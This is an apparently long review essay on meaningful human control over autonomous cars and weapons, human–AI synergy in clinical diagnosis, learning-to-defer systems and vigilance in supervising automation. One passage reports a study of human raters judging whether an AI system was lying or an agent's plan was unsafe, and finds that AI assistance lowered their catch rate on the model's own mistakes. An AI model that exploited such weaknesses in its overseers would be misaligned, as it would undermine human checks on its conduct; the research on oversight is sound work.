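They proposed instead to arrange reasons by how close they are to the action. Suppose a car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway, because she wants to go home, because she wants an early night, because she wants to do well at work tomorrow. All of these explain the same turn. The intention to steer right is a proximal reason, close to the action in time and narrow in content. The plan to get home safely is a distal reason, more remote and covering the whole trip.

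Kozlovski describes a passenger who wants to get home in time for a football match, but who also wants to arrive safely and would not want the car to take sharp turns at high speed. The car could stay in its lane, brake for obstacles and merge correctly, yet take every bend as fast as the tyres allow. It would be responding to one proximal reason after another and getting her home for the match, but she would never have agreed to be driven like this. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, draw the general lesson that a system can track proximal reasons impeccably and fail to track distal ones. The reverse can also happen. A car might follow a sensible plan for the whole trip but fail to respond when the passenger presses the brake because she has seen a child between two parked cars.

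Switching to manual mode doesn't necessarily give the driver meaningful control. The wheels then respond directly to her proximal reasons, or immediate intentions, but she may be tired or angry and drive in a way that defeats her plan to get home safely. A car that brakes for a pedestrian she hasn't seen does what she would want, even though she didn't press the brake. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that a car can have more autonomy and be under more human control at the same time, as long as it responds to the right plans. Some of these plans belong to people outside the car. Traffic lights and road signs, for example, express the intentions of planners and lawmakers.

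The handover between modes is a harder test, mainly because of tracing. A manufacturer may know that its software fails in certain conditions and that drivers are slow to take over, but have customers accept responsibility in the terms and conditions. The driver accepts, but badly overestimates both the car and her own ability to step in. This is the same problem as with the programmers and commanders, except that the driver has signed an agreement. The agreement may settle who pays, but it doesn't help her understand the car's limits or her own.

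Mecacci and Santoni de Sio treat tracking and tracing as criteria that a system can meet to a greater or lesser extent, rather than as ideal conditions. That makes the theory more useful to engineers, who can compare how well two designs meet the criteria, but it also means that somebody has to decide how fully a system must meet them.

### Whose reasons count?

The passenger may not mind if the car goes a little over the speed limit or ignores a stop sign that everyone ignores, but other road users may mind a lot. Arranging reasons by distance doesn't resolve this conflict, because a distant reason, such as a getaway driver's long-term plan, isn't necessarily a better one.

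The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, which actually count in favour of an action, rather than motivating reasons, which are the considerations that move someone to act. A driver who speeds up because she wrongly believes the road is clear has a motivating reason to speed up but no normative one. Veluwenkamp's argument rests on guidance control, the idea from which the theory started. An addict's behaviour closely follows the desires that move her, but she lacks control because she can't respond to the good reasons for stopping. If a machine only had to follow its user's desires, the user could count as being in meaningful control of it while having no more control than the addict has over herself.

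This seems right as a reading of Fischer and Ravizza, but it makes the case of the criminal commander harder to explain. Her weapon responds to the reasons that move her, but there are no good reasons for an unlawful attack. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon therefore seems to fail the tracking condition, although she is obviously to blame for what it does. One possible answer is that responsibility doesn't always require meaningful control at the time. The drunk driver, for example, is to blame partly because he gave up control.

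Veluwenkamp also identified a problem for the theory itself. Many moral philosophers, including most consequentialists, think that a good reason is a reason for everyone. If harm to a pedestrian is a reason for anyone to stop the car, then a car that stops is tracking everyone's reasons, and we can't use tracking to identify who in particular is in control. Baum and colleagues, who accept that the reasons must be normative, reply that people have many of their reasons because of their roles. The head of a research group has a duty to make time for her own students, and a program that manages her calendar should respond to that duty as hers. They admit that this limits the theory to cases in which somebody has a suitable role. That limit is acceptable for a research group or an army, where roles are usually clear, but it is more of a problem for a product that anyone can download.

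Even if we know whose reasons count, those reasons may not settle what to do. Kozlovski argues that reasons sometimes fail to single out one best action, which creates difficulties for both tracking and tracing. This may not matter much when a car chooses between a slightly faster route and a slightly smoother one, but it matters more when a program ranks two job applicants with very different kinds of merit. The program will put one first, and the manager who reads the list may never learn that the reasons she cares about didn't require that order.

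### Three roles for people

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reached their account by a different route. Amoroso is an international lawyer and Tamburrini a philosopher of technology, and they asked what existing law and ethics require of people in war. They concluded that people must keep three roles:

- As "fail-safe actors", they prevent a malfunctioning weapon from attacking civilians or causing excessive damage.
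- As "accountability attractors", they have enough control for a court to convict them fairly if the weapon commits what would be a war crime.
- As "moral agency enactors", they ensure that decisions about people's lives, bodies and property come from a moral agent and not from a machine.

The argument for the fail-safe role is that a person could catch some of a weapon's mistakes, even if the weapon makes fewer mistakes overall than soldiers do. In tests designed to fool them, image-recognition systems have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, errors a person would easily avoid. Amoroso and Tamburrini explicitly appeal here to the "complementary strengths and weaknesses" of people and machines.

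The other two roles don't require people to be better than weapons at anything. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The Israeli Harpy NG can fly over an area for up to nine hours, looking for enemy radar to attack. If the enemy moves a radar next to a school in the eighth hour, the commander who launched the weapon can say that nobody could have foreseen it, and its programmers and manufacturer can say much the same. Some people have suggested that the state should pay for any harm to civilians, whoever was at fault. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that compensation can't replace criminal law, because it repairs damage but doesn't condemn or punish the people who did wrong.

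Amoroso and Tamburrini base the third role on human dignity. Following the philosopher Robert Sparrow, they hold that even in war we must acknowledge an enemy as a person, and that nobody does so if a machine makes the decision to kill. Another philosopher, Susanne Burri, sees no more disrespect in this than in a lion hunting its prey, which is to say none. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that she reduces the decision to a check on whether the target is legitimate, when a soldier can also decide to spare a legitimate target. This argument will persuade only readers who already think it matters who decides, as well as what they decide.

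The three roles are only partly a complementary division of work. The fail-safe role is fully complementary, because people and machines make different mistakes. If weapons stopped making the mistakes that people can catch, the case for this role would weaken, but the other two roles would remain. In those roles, a person arguably also supplies something the machine lacks, since we can't punish a machine or treat it as a moral agent. But this moral and legal status need not make the attack more accurate, and a commander who is properly accountable for every strike could still make the targeting worse.

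The roles do depend on each other in one respect, because it would be unfair to convict an officer who had no chance of noticing that the weapon was about to hit a bus. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore also call for weapons that give operators understandable information and the reasons for a proposed attack, and for training that covers what each weapon gets wrong.

### Does the technology erode moral agency?

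All of these accounts assume that people can act as moral agents if they have enough information, time and training. The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts this in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. She also draws on Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, but concludes that weapons with AI undermine them. In her view, such a weapon consists of sensors, networks, software and people, and working inside it changes how those people understand their decisions, so it is not a neutral tool.

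Schwarz describes three kinds of limit on human control. The first is cognitive. People slip into the automatic reasoning that worried Sharkey, and they also attribute intentions and expertise to a system whose workings they can't see. The second is epistemic. The system can't process anything that nobody has turned into data, and the operator often can't tell what its recommendations are based on. She might know enough about a human commander's background and prejudices to challenge orders that put people with darker skin at greater risk, but she has no comparable knowledge of a program. The third is temporal. A system that works in fractions of a second leaves little time for moral thought and makes every suggestion feel urgent.

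One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army programme for ground vehicles. The software presents a list of "objects of interest" and the operator chooses among them. This is the second level on Sharkey's scale, which he thought might be acceptable if the person had time to deliberate. If Schwarz is right, time may not be enough, because the software has already selected the objects the operator will deliberate about.

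Training is an obvious remedy, but Schwarz responds that engineers have to update AI systems so often that operators may never form a reliable picture of how they work. That may be true of some systems, but an army can decide how often to update its weapons, and it can retrain people each time. The tracing condition offers a better reply, because it doesn't require the person who understands the system to be the operator. Someone who spends weeks deciding where a weapon may be used isn't under pressure from its speed. The epistemic limit still applies to that person, since even the programmers of AlphaGo, the system that beat a Go grandmaster, said that its moves were out of their hands. Whether this defeats tracing depends on how much a person must understand, which Kozlovski found vague.

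Some supporters of tracking and tracing regard Schwarz as an ally. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* cites the limits she describes to explain why it isn't enough to have an operator somewhere in the chain. Her more ambitious claim is that people who make lethal decisions through such systems may gradually lose their moral skills, much as Bainbridge argued that plant operators' skills fade. This hypothesis is reasonable, but Schwarz supports it mainly with research on how people defer to computers and how soldiers perceive autonomous weapons, which doesn't measure whether anyone's moral judgment declines over the years. She doesn't want to abandon meaningful human control as a legal concept, because it can secure a minimum of human involvement.

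### Is the requirement a ban in disguise?

While Schwarz thinks meaningful control may be impossible, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) thinks some of its advocates have made it impossible by definition. If a person must control each individual attack as it happens, no weapon that chooses its own targets after launch can be under meaningful control. Wood calls such interpretations "bans in disguise". They would also rule out anti-missile systems that hardly anyone objects to, and perhaps munitions that split into several warheads with separate targets.

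The charge that the requirement is a disguised ban is only partly fair. Article 36 introduced the phrase in an effort to prohibit fully autonomous weapons, and Wood quotes Human Rights Watch openly stating that only a ban could guarantee meaningful control. The charge is fairer against anyone who presents the requirement as a neutral test that any weapon might pass. The objection about anti-missile systems is more serious, because it shows that the strict reading forbids things its supporters may not have meant to forbid.

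Amoroso and Tamburrini try to meet it with a strict default and a list of exceptions that states would have to agree on. They use a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale:

| Human involvement | When it would be acceptable |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| A person chooses from targets that a program suggests | By default |
| A person approves a target that a program selects | By agreed exception, such as for targets that people chose at the planning stage, or in places without civilians |
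| A person can veto an attack by the program | By agreed exception, only for defence against objects such as missiles |
| No further human involvement after activation | Not acceptable, unless limits on time and place are so tight that people have in effect chosen the targets |

This is more permissive than Sharkey, who rejected the last three levels outright. It allows some autonomy but comes close to banning it in weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

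Wood would allow more. Like Boardman and McNeish, he relies on limits that people set beforehand, and his main example is an anti-tank weapon that can't tell a tank from a bulldozer. A responsible commander could keep it away from farms and building sites, use it only at night when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery, and programme it to switch itself off after an hour. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the outcome is terrible, but Wood doesn't think it shows a lack of control. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building can't be certain who is inside or where the fragments will go, and we still say he controls the grenade.

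Wood also thinks that the tracking condition is too strict. His office thermostat keeps the room at the temperature he has set. If a colleague with a medical condition visits, Wood has a moral reason to make the room warmer, but the thermostat will not respond to that reason. It is still under his control, and he is at fault if he forgets to change the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could reply that the system they have in mind includes the person as well as the device, and that a thermostat and an attentive owner together do respond to the colleague's needs. That reply is weaker if the owner can only change the setting early in the morning, as Wood goes on to suppose. It is weaker for the same reason when nobody can recall a weapon.

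The main disagreement is about how specific a person's choice has to be. The British Brimstone missile has a mode in which it searches for targets inside a "kill box" that an operator has marked out. Amoroso and Tamburrini call this a borderline case but would not make an exception for it, because the missile, not the operator, picks the vehicle. They add that an earlier version, which had only this mode, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person choose the target with a laser. Wood, by contrast, holds that if a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in a certain grid square and sends a suitable weapon to do it, the combatant meant to attack each vehicle that the weapon attacks.

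Tracking suggests comparing such cases by asking what would happen if civilians entered the area. Wood's anti-tank weapon would attack a bulldozer if it met one, so its safety depends entirely on the commander being right that there will be none. That judgment may be sound for an hour at night in a place the commander knows well, but it is much less sound for nine hours over a town.

Wood doesn't believe that a person's presence makes a system safe either. He distinguishes systems that extend a person's will from systems to which people hand over their will. His main example of the second kind is software that recommends targets. A person makes every final decision, but if she routinely defers to the recommendations, Wood thinks she has no meaningful control. He thereby concedes a good part of Schwarz's argument. His distinction also implies that a weapon no one is watching could be under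 more human control than one that waits for a person's approval before each strike. Wood adds that recommendation software need not undermine control, since its design and the training of its users can make a large difference.

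## When does a person's contribution improve the result?

A person is often kept beside a machine to catch its mistakes. Amoroso and Tamburrini's fail-safe role and the radiologist's second look at a mammogram both depend on this. But the person can also overrule the machine when it is right, so she improves the result only if she corrects it more often than she wrongly overrules it. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) derives exact conditions for synergy from this observation and compares them with the results of seven clinical studies.

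### Counting right and wrong decisions

Campagner and colleagues describe each case with three digits, which record in order whether the person's own judgment, the machine's output and the final decision were right (1) or wrong (0). In a 101 case, the person correctly overruled the machine, while in a 010 case she overruled it even though it was right.

In the earlier example of a hundred scans that all contain a cancer, when only the program was right, the radiologist followed it 6 times (011) and overruled it 4 times (010). When only she was right, she overruled the program twice (101) and followed it 3 times (100). By overruling the program, she caught 2 cancers it had missed but missed 4 it had found, so the pair missed two more than the program alone. By following it, she caught 6 cancers she would have missed on her own but missed 3 she would have found, so the pair missed three fewer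 than she would have without it.

Sometimes the person and the machine agree but the final decision goes against both. A clinician might look again and realise that they were both wrong (001), or talk herself out of an answer that they both had right (110). Let each code stand for the number of cases with that pattern. The final decision is right in 001 + 011 + 101 + 111 cases, and the machine is right in 010 + 011 + 110 + 111. Two patterns appear in both sums and cancel out, so the final decision is more accurate than the machine when

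101 − 010 > 110 − 001

The person is right in 100 + 101 + 110 + 111 cases. By the same subtraction, the final decision is more accurate than the person when

011 − 100 > 110 − 001

Synergy requires both inequalities to hold. The right-hand side is the net harm from overturning answers that the person and the machine shared. If no shared answers are overturned, it is zero, and the conditions become 101 > 010 and 011 > 100.

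Campagner and colleagues use "human correction" (101 > 010) to mean that when the two disagree and the final decision follows the person, the person is right more often than the machine. "Algorithmic correction" (011 > 100) means that when the final decision follows the machine instead, the machine is right more often than the person. Human correction is enough for synergy if the machine alone is more accurate than the person alone and the final decision never overturns an answer they share. Under those conditions, human correction makes the result more accurate than the machine, and therefore more accurate than the person too.

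### Knee scans and colorectal lesions

In all seven studies, clinicians gave their own diagnosis, then saw the machine's, then made a final decision. The first diagnosis records what each clinician thought before the machine could influence her. In one study, radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with the help of a simulated AI system. In another, 21 endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from 504 video clips with the help of a real one. The table gives the number of decisions of each kind.

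| Code | Person | Machine | Final decision | Knee MRI | Colorectal lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | wrong | wrong | wrong | 82 | 1,126 |
| 001 | wrong | wrong | right | 1 | 245 |
| 010 | wrong | right | wrong | 238 | 251 |
| 011 | wrong | right | right | 46 | 827 |
| 100 | right | wrong | wrong | 21 | 540 |
| 101 | right | wrong | right | 202 | 954 |
| 110 | right | right | wrong | 11 | 173 |
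| 111 | right | right | right | 947 | 6,464 |

The radiologists correctly overruled the machine 202 times and incorrectly overruled it 238 times. The difference is −36, and it had to exceed 10 (11 − 1), so human correction fails. The final decisions were 77% accurate, compared with 76% for the radiologists alone and 80% for the machine. The machine helped the radiologists a little, since 46 − 21 = 25 is more than 10, but a hospital that cared only about accuracy would have done better to accept the machine's answer every time.

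The endoscopists correctly overruled their machine 954 times and incorrectly overruled it 251 times. The difference, 703, is far above the threshold, which is −72 here because changing answers they had shared with the machine did more good than harm. They also followed the machine correctly 827 times and incorrectly 540 times, a net gain of 287. The result was synergy, since the final decisions were 80% accurate, compared with 77% for the endoscopists alone and 73% for the machine.

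The endoscopists did better because they were more selective about when to keep their own answers. When the radiologists disagreed with the machine, they kept their own answer in 91% of the cases where they were right and 84% of those where they were wrong. The endoscopists kept 64% of their right answers and only 23% of their wrong ones. They gave up a larger share of their correct diagnoses than the radiologists did, but made up for it by giving up far more of their mistakes.

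How selective a person needs to be depends on who is usually right when the two disagree. Leaving aside the overturned agreements, human correction holds when

(share of right answers kept) ÷ (share of wrong answers kept) > (disagreements the machine gets right) ÷ (disagreements the person gets right)

In the knee study, the machine was right in 284 disagreements and the radiologists in 223. To improve the result, the radiologists had to be at least 1.27 times as likely to keep their own answer when it was right as when it was wrong, but they were only 1.08 times as likely. The endoscopists needed a ratio of only 0.72, because they were right in most of their disagreements with the machine, and their actual ratio was 2.7.

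### The dominance trap

Synergy appeared in three of the seven studies: the colorectal one, one on spinal X-rays and one on the severity of ulcerative colitis. In the other four, the machine was more accurate than the clinicians, and their corrections did not improve on its results. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap", in which a strong machine can prevent synergy because people fail to identify the cases it gets wrong. Such cases are often called "broken leg" cases, after an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl. A formula may predict well whether a man will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula.

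As a machine improves, it is right in a larger share of its disagreements with a person, so the person must be more selective about when to overrule it. If the machine is right in nine disagreements out of ten, she improves on its results only if she is more than nine times as likely to keep her own answer when it is right as when it is wrong. A clinician whose skill and habits stayed the same could therefore go from improving the results to worsening them when the hospital bought a better program.

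Campagner and colleagues also suggest that people come to rely too much on a strong machine and stop correcting it. That may happen over years of use, but their counts don't show it. In the four studies without synergy, this automation bias was the smaller problem. Clinicians who were right when the machine was wrong gave up their answer in only 9% to 15% of cases, compared with 36% in the colorectal study. They lost far more accuracy by keeping their own wrong answers when the machine was right, which they did in 59% to 84% of cases. Asking clinicians for a diagnosis first may have contributed, since people tend to defend an answer they have already given.

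There are also reasons to be cautious about the three successes. The largest gain, about nine percentage points, came from the X-ray study, which had only seven orthopaedists and twelve images. In all three studies the clinicians were already more accurate than the machine, though in the X-ray study the difference was only three correct answers (227 to 224).

### What experiments found on average

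The same pattern appears in a much larger body of research. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare scores from different tasks, the paper used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by how widely the scores vary and corrects for small samples. A value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

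On average, combinations of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The combination outperformed both when the person was better alone (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54).

Two of the experiments show this well because they used the same interface, the same pool of participants and AI systems that were 73% accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so involving them made the AI's results worse. In identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Thomas Malone's explanation, in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, is that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but the selectivity condition means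 they would have an advantage even without this skill, because they are right more often when they and the AI disagree.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone when participants had to choose between fixed options (g = −0.27), and seemed to do better when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The result for creative tasks rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work contains routine parts that people can hand over to the AI, while in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then chose between them. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the person and the AI in advance. Showing people the AI's confidence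 or an explanation of its answer did not reliably affect synergy.

Nearly all of this research predates today's AI systems. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They used AI agents to find the papers and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI on its own, combinations again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Synergy tended to be greater when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This supports the old idea of dividing up the work, but it is a correlation, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

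### Could people learn when to trust the machine?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026, first posted December 2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, attributed much of the disappointing result to the design of the experiments. In their reanalysis of the 2024 data, a typical study consisted of a single session of about 30 trials with no practice. Only 10 of the 74 papers described conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. In the others, participants had to judge when the AI was reliable without this feedback.

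Synergy was slightly positive with feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly negative without it (g = −0.17), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when participants also saw explanations of the AI's answers. In those conditions, synergy was positive with feedback (g = 0.30) and negative without it (g = −0.31). Explanations can make any answer sound convincing, so they may help only people who can learn which ones to believe.

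Berger and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. No study in the set experimentally varied feedback, and only 24 results came from conditions with both feedback and explanations. They also examined three studies that had recorded every trial and found that participants learned to side with a more accurate AI when they had useful signals. But learning to side with a better AI can at most bring the pair up to the AI's performance. To do better, people have to learn in which cases to decide against it.

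Feedback may also be hard to provide outside the laboratory. A radiologist who recalls a healthy patient can learn of her mistake within weeks, but if she and the program both miss a cancer, it may go undetected for years.

### Independent judgment and shared errors

No amount of feedback will help if the person is wrong whenever the machine is wrong. The number of cases in which she could correct it is limited by how far their errors overlap:

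(person right, machine wrong) = (machine wrong) − (both wrong)

Suppose a person and a machine are each wrong in 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases (0.2 × 0.2). In another 16%, only the machine is wrong, so the person could correct it. If both are wrong in 15% of cases, she could correct it in only 5%. If they make exactly the same errors, she could never correct it, however carefully she checked.

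Baum and Laux distinguish separate from hybrid intelligence by asking whether the person could have formed the same judgment without the machine. This test helps explain where shared errors might come from. A judge who sees a program's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend also has the facts of the case, her impressions and her own legal reasoning, so she could have reached the same sentence without the estimate. The surgeon in their example, who uses an augmented-reality display, has no such independent source, so if the display puts a tissue boundary in the wrong place, the surgeon probably will too.

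The test doesn't measure how often errors coincide. Two radiologists who never meet may miss the same tumour because it is faint or because they trained with the same textbooks. But a judgment that passes the test has a source besides the machine, so it might be right when the machine is wrong. If a person's judgment fails the test, an organisation that counts her as an independent check probably overestimates how many errors she will catch. Baum and Laux suggest comparing such a person's judgments with independent benchmarks and having someone further from the daily work review the overall pattern.

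Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often people who check the work of AI systems get the same questions wrong as a model does. They gave 416 raters nearly 4,000 questions, such as whether an AI system was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe, and took the most common answer among three raters for each question. These answers were right 62.5% of the time, and those from Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. On another 12.7%, the people were right and the model was wrong, so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78%.

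The researchers then tried two ways of helping the raters, and with both, the raters did worse on the questions that the model got wrong. In the first, raters saw the model's three best answers in random order, with a short reason for each. Their overall accuracy barely changed (61.7%), but their accuracy on the model's mistakes fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. In the second, Google's Gemini broke the question into smaller parts and filled in the answers it was confident of. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on Gemini's mistakes fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. An organisation that looked only at overall accuracy would have counted the second method as a success and missed this decline. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole drop.

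People can also misjudge how much evidence a machine's agreement provides. If a radiologist suspects cancer because of a shadow on a scan, and a program flags the scan because of the same shadow, the program's result adds little, but she may treat it as independent evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that someone who makes this mistake can make worse decisions with the machine's help than without it.

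One remedy is to train machines to make different mistakes from people, though instructing a language model to do so doesn't seem to be enough. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that people and language models tended to err in the same direction when forecasting. Prompting the models to predict and correct human errors, take a contrarian view or rely on different information did not reliably remove the correlation. Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the machine's, as in the clinical studies. This keeps the machine's output in that case from influencing their answer, but it can't make a clinician independent of a program that has shaped her sense of danger over several years.

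### Letting a machine decide who decides

If people are bad at knowing when to overrule a machine, perhaps a machine can learn when to pass a case to a person. The idea that a classifier could decline to answer goes back to the 1950s. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) developed it into "learning to defer", in which a system learns both to answer cases and to pass some to a person, taking into account that person's strengths and biases.

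Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the ideal rule. The system passes a case to the person when

probability that the person is right ≥ probability that the machine's best answer is right

The program's and the person's chances of being right both vary from case to case. If a program is 70% likely to be right about a certain kind of scan and the radiologist is 85% likely to be, it should pass the scan to her. If she is only 60% likely to be right, the program should keep the scan, even though it has a 30% chance of being wrong. If the program passed her every scan that was difficult for it, she would get many that were even more difficult for her.

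The system therefore needs to know how the person performs on different kinds of cases. Comparing its confidence with the person's is no substitute, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved for yes-or-no questions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They assumed that both parties are "calibrated", meaning, for example, that 70% of the cases to which a party gives a 70% chance of cancer turn out to be cancer. Even then, any fixed rule for combining their estimates, such as taking the average or siding with whoever is more confident, will in some situations do worse than the less accurate party, unless the rule practically always sides with the same one.

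A calibrated estimate can still mislead, because the radiologist's 95% is an average over all the cases in which she is that confident. She may be wrong in most of the few cases where the program strongly disagrees, and neither party's estimate would reveal it. The only exception is complete certainty, since someone who is calibrated and completely certain is always right. Peng and colleagues conclude that one party could safely make all the decisions while the other overrides only obvious errors. Otherwise, a guarantee requires either independent estimates or data on how the two parties' answers relate to each other and to the truth. Learning to defer relies on such data.

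Such data can go out of date. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists among its limitations that the analysis needs recorded answers from the experts and assumes that conditions stay the same after training. Experts' performance can change even within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity (the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared) fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A system that had learned only a radiologist's average performance would send her too many scans in the late morning. Mou and colleagues built a system that adjusts to the expert's recent record, and in tests with simulated experts it was more accurate than standard methods. However, it can track an expert's performance only through the cases it sends her, and only if somebody later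 checks her answers.

People may also behave differently because a machine has passed them a case. Researchers long assumed that they wouldn't. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) points out that earlier work had evaluated deferral using answers from people who didn't know they were on a team with an AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption with 259 clinicians, who had to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes that can occur in any combination. An AI system gave a prediction for each cause, but for some clinicians it withheld the predictions that were likely to be wrong and displayed a message that it "defers to you".

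On the causes that the AI got wrong, clinicians working alone chose the right treatment 62% of the time. Seeing the wrong predictions lowered this to 50%. Withholding the predictions recovered part of the loss, but clinicians then left patients' conditions untreated more often than when they worked without AI. Perhaps they took a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more dangerous mistake for these patients. Their experiment also favored the AI, since the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold.

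Shi and colleagues tried a simpler approach, in which a program chose between answers that people and models had already given. They tested 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results were on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better of the two alone. A program that always chose the better answer would have gained more than ten points, but the available confidence measures didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well enough to achieve this.

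Deferral also changes what the person controls. If a program passes only some scans to a radiologist, she has full authority over those but none over the rest, where the program may assign high confidence to a wrong answer. The program's designers have in effect decided when human judgment counts. They may have decided well, but if a patient is harmed by a mistake on a scan the radiologist never received, she can't reasonably be blamed for missing it.

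### Is synergy the right test?

Synergy is usually measured against the better of the two parties over a whole set of cases. Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, considers a stricter standard, the better answer in each case. A procedure that picks one of the two answers can at best match this standard. None of the seven clinical studies would pass. In the colorectal study, someone who always knew which answer to trust would have been right 87% of the time, while the endoscopists were right 80% of the time. Nobody always knows this, so the standard seems too strict as a test of whether to involve people at all. It is more useful as a measure of how much improvement is still possible.

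*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* raises the more basic objection that synergy is a poor standard on its own, however we measure it. A bad program and an untrained person achieve synergy if they do slightly better together than either does alone, and the result can still be poor. A person working with a perfect machine can't achieve synergy, because nothing beats a perfect score, even though simply accepting the machine's answers would be very reliable. Synergy also doesn't measure the size of the gain or the resources it requires. A team that catches one more cancer in ten thousand scans by spending twice as long on each has achieved it, and so has a team that halves its errors with no extra resources. A gain on average may also hide worse results for some group of patients.

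Another problem is that we can only establish synergy afterwards, once we know the right answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the program about the patient in front of her. The paper therefore proposes treating a record of synergy as one piece of evidence that a procedure is reliable, alongside evidence about how well it has been validated, how it performs for different groups, and how an organisation trains its staff and monitors the results. The aim is to work out when a patient or a regulator has good reason to accept what a person and a machine have concluded together.

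That seems a better question than whether the person and machine together did better than either alone on some set of cases. But the comparison is still needed, because a procedure can be reliable entirely because of the machine. The radiologists in the knee study were right 77% of the time with the machine's help, and only a comparison with the machine alone shows that giving them the final say made the diagnoses less accurate.

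## Can people stay attentive to a machine that is usually right?

The clinicians in those seven studies examined every case and gave a diagnosis before they saw the machine's. Few supervisors work like that for long. Someone who has watched a program make thousands of correct decisions may stop checking them properly, and then even good judgment will do little to catch the program's mistakes.

Psychologists distinguish four effects that are easy to lump together as inattention. Suppose a nurse supervises a program that watches patients for signs of deterioration:

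- The vigilance decrement is a fall in her detection of rare signals as the watch goes on. After an hour she overlooks a change on the screen that she would have spotted in the first ten minutes.
- Loss of awareness means that she no longer has a current picture of the situation. The program fails, and she needs several minutes to work out what has been happening to the patient.
- Complacency means that she checks the program less than its reliability warrants. It has been right for months, so she gets on with her paperwork.
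- Automation bias means that she follows the program when it is wrong, or misses a problem because the program didn't flag it. It shows a patient as stable, so she discounts his grey face.

The distinction matters because a break may help a tired watcher but does nothing for a fresh one who trusts the program too much.

### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to try hard, but they missed more blips on their screens as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance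 and Target Detection*, a chapter from the National Academies Press. In later experiments, the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Since the 1960s many of them have used signal detection theory, which treats everything the watcher sees as evidence of varying strength. The evidence is stronger on average when a signal is present, but the two ranges overlap. The watcher's sensitivity is

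d′ = (average evidence with a signal − average evidence without one) ÷ standard deviation

She also has a criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before she reports a signal. A fall in d′ means she has become worse at telling signals from everything else. If her criterion rises instead, she can still tell them apart as well as before but needs stronger evidence to report one, so she misses more signals and raises fewer false alarms.

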